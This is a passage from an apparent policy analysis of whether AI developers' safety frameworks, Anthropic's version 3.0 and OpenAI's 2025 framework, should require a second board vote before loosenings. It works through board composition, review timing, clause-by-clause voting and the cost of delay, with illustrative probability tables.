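If those six had held the confirming vote and the newcomer had opposed the change, two of the other five would have had to switch sides to force even a 3–3 tie, which the chief executive could probably have broken in favour of his own proposal. If he was certain to vote yes, the newcomer was equally likely to vote yes or no, and each of the other four had a one-in-five chance of switching to no, the change would have had about a 1.4% chance of failing. New trustees joined in the summer and autumn, but they didn't replace any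 of these directors.

There had been more turnover before the first vote. Karnofsky began pushing for the rewrite in February 2025. By the time the board approved it, two trustees, Kanika Bahl and Zach Robinson, had left, and two new trustees and two new directors had joined. Under double passage, turnover doesn't count if it happens while a proposal is still private. The year of preparation also suggests that the board was not reacting to a single rival's launch, so a short cooling-off period would probably have changed little.

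OpenAI's framework lets the company's leadership decide on changes to it. Whichever event OpenAI had waited for, Sam Altman or someone he designated would have made the decision both before and after it, unless the board had reversed the decision. The OpenAI Foundation's first new directors after April 2025 seem to have joined 15 months later, and the Safety and Security Committee's first new member 17 months later. By then OpenAI was already replacing the framework.

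| Event after the change | Anthropic's version 3.0 | OpenAI's April 2025 framework |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Board election | One new decider, whom the trust chose; the stockholders' three directors stayed | Only a later date, since management decides and shareholders elected nobody |
| New trustees or Foundation directors | New selectors, same deciders | New selectors, same deciders |
| Changed safety committee | No committee votes on the policy | One new overseer, same deciders |
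| External review | New information, mostly on other questions | New information, but 19 months later |
| Next model | New information within 42 to 105 days | New information after about three months, but little after one day |

The table leaves out ballots of shareholders, users or employees, because a company can hold one at any time and there is no later date to look up.

An external review would have helped less with version 3.0 than with most loosenings. METR reviewed parts of Anthropic's risk analysis in March and May 2026, and a similar team could have checked whether the tests were as ambiguous as Anthropic believed. But the main argument for the rewrite was about how rivals and governments would react to a pause, and testing a model can't settle that. Researchers who study policy might have been better reviewers. By 17 March, three weeks after the change, Williams and Freund had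 published their assessment and moved from opposition towards cautious approval. If they were typical, a confirming vote a month later would have been easier to win than the first, and it would have given the loosening some credibility.

OpenAI had no standing outside reviewers in 2025, though it could have hired some. Its first embedded assessors started in November 2026. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists their protocols, which include disclosure of conflicts and cooling-off periods. Reviewers with those protections could have asked in 2025 why OpenAI left the change on fine-tuned models out of its own summary.

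Waiting for the next model before voting again could have given directors important evidence about one change in version 3.0. In February, Anthropic removed the references to cyber operations without giving a reason. Cyber operations had been a capability under active assessment, but never a formal risk category. Six weeks later, the company limited Mythos Preview to a small group of organisations, mainly because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. A board voting again in April would have had reason to ask whether cyber operations should return to the policy. None of the change summaries for versions 3.1 to 3.4 mentions restoring them, though Anthropic did build cyber safeguards outside the policy.

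In the OpenAI case, the usefulness of the second vote depends on which model counts. OpenAI released o3, its first model under the new framework, on 16 April 2025, one day after publishing the text. If o3 had counted, the second vote would have added nothing. In July OpenAI launched an agent, the first product it treated as "High" risk in biology, and GPT-5 followed in August, 114 days after the framework. Either release would have shown managers how the new rules worked on a model that needed serious safeguards.

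### Voting on a mixed revision

A rule that requires a second vote only for loosenings has to cover revisions that both loosen and tighten the policy. Version 3.0, for example, dropped the commitment to pause but introduced Risk Reports. A test of whether a revision loosens the policy overall would be easy to abuse, because a developer could add a new report to every loosening and call the result an improvement. Careful readers applying that test to version 3.0 would also have disagreed with each other, and even the same readers would have reached different answers in different weeks.

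Testing each clause separately is more practical. Someone outside the management team could ask whether the new clause allows any model or action that the old one would have blocked. If a model could do an entry-level researcher's job and Anthropic had written no case for its safety, the old policy would have blocked it and the new one would not, so that change is a loosening. The duty to publish Risk Reports allows nothing new, so it is not a loosening.

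Some clauses would still be hard to classify. Version 3.0 commits Anthropic to maintaining its existing protections against biological misuse whatever rivals do, which is stricter on paper than the old footnote that might have let Anthropic weaken them. The 2023 version of OpenAI's framework barred the release of any model that still scored above "medium" risk after safeguards. The 2025 version allows the release of models with "High" capability if safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk. The two rules may have much the same effect, because the 2023 score took safeguards into account and the 2025 "High" rating does not, though critics took the new rule as permission to release high-risk models.

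A board can also get different results by voting on clauses together or one at a time. Suppose all seven directors want a rewrite like version 3.0, but five would rather keep the references to cyber operations. If they vote on the whole text, it passes 7 to 0 and the references disappear. If they vote on that clause separately, only two directors confirm its removal, so the references stay.

Karnofsky's defence makes a good argument against splitting the text. He thought the new Roadmap was incompatible with the old policy, because staff would have had two plans, one for what they could achieve and another for what would make the risk very low. He made a weaker claim about Risk Reports, but expected the old policy to distort them, because an honest admission of high risk could have triggered a pause. If he was right, a board that confirmed the additions and rejected the removals could have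 ended up with a worse policy than either the old or the new one.

This is better supported for the Roadmap than for the reports. In May 2025, under the old policy, Anthropic published a report on its safeguards that it later called a "proto-Risk Report" and found useful. Two weeks before it rewrote the policy, it published another, on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic could evidently write such reports while the commitment to pause was in force, though it may have written them more guardedly because of it.

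A reasonable compromise would let tightenings take effect after one vote and require a second vote only for loosenings. Anthropic would then have started its Risk Reports in February and, until the confirming vote, kept its implied commitment to pause. Directors could have read at least one report before deciding whether the reports were an adequate replacement for that commitment. After the loosening passed, the board could not have quietly dropped the reports, because that would have been another loosening and required two votes.

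If the loosening lapsed, the developer would be bound by both the old commitments and the new ones, so next time it might offer no new safeguards until after the second vote. To reduce this risk, the rule could let a developer link particular clauses in advance, so that a tightening expires if the loosening paired with it fails. An outside reviewer or the trustees would have to agree that the clauses depended on each other. Otherwise, a board could link every clause and bring back the single vote on the whole text.

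### The price of delaying a good change

Version 3.0 may well have been the right decision. If so, waiting would have done harm, and Karnofsky thought the harm was substantial. He called the change urgent and wished it had happened much sooner because, in his view, the old policy was distorting Anthropic's planning and risk assessment every day. A second vote after the release of Claude 5 would have kept that policy in force for another 105 days, while the company was assessing Mythos Preview, its most capable model yet. That would have been a bad time to prolong the pressure to find that a model was below a threshold, if that pressure was as strong as he described.

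On the other hand, Anthropic was preparing for a problem it had not yet met. Version 3.0 describes a world in which careful developers pause and careless ones overtake them, and says that "this situation has not yet arisen". As far as anyone outside the company could tell, the commitment to pause was not about to stop a training run in February. Karnofsky replied to a similar objection that changing the policy at the last moment would look much worse than a considered revision, and that the last moment might come fairly soon. That is a good reason to start early but a weaker reason to finish in one vote, since a company that starts early can usually leave some months between two votes.

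A rough calculation shows when the wait is worthwhile. Suppose a proposed loosening has an 80% chance of being right, and the second vote comes after 3.5 months. If delaying a good change loses one unit of value per month, the expected loss from waiting is 0.8 × 3.5, or 2.8 units. The benefit depends on how often the second vote stops a bad change. The table assumes that the second vote never stops a good change, and ignores any protection the old rule gives during the wait.

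| Chance that the second vote stops a bad change | Harm a bad change must do for the wait to pay off |
| --- | --- |
| 66%, as with a board that a good review might persuade | About 21 units (2.8 / (0.2 × 0.66)) |
| 12%, as with two random newcomers on a board of seven | About 117 units (2.8 / (0.2 × 0.12)) |
| 1.4%, as with Anthropic's board after May 2026 | 1,000 units (2.8 / (0.2 × 0.014)) |

The delay is equally inconvenient in every row. Even 1,000 months' worth of inconvenience might be worth accepting for a safeguard against mass casualties. But a developer that accepts the delay should want the best second decision it can get, and waiting for a slightly different board would have gained Anthropic very little.

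The harm from delay also varies by clause. OpenAI could have left its clause on rivals pending for months without losing anything, unless a rival made a dangerous release in the meantime. Delaying the end of persuasion testing would mainly have used staff time, unless a model had scored too high to release. The gap in the rules for "Critical" models, which Astra exposed in August 2026, would have been much harder to leave open.

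Karnofsky wanted some friction in changing the policy, but less than he had met with version 3.0, which took him about a year to get through the company. A confirming vote after the release of Mythos Preview would have added six weeks.
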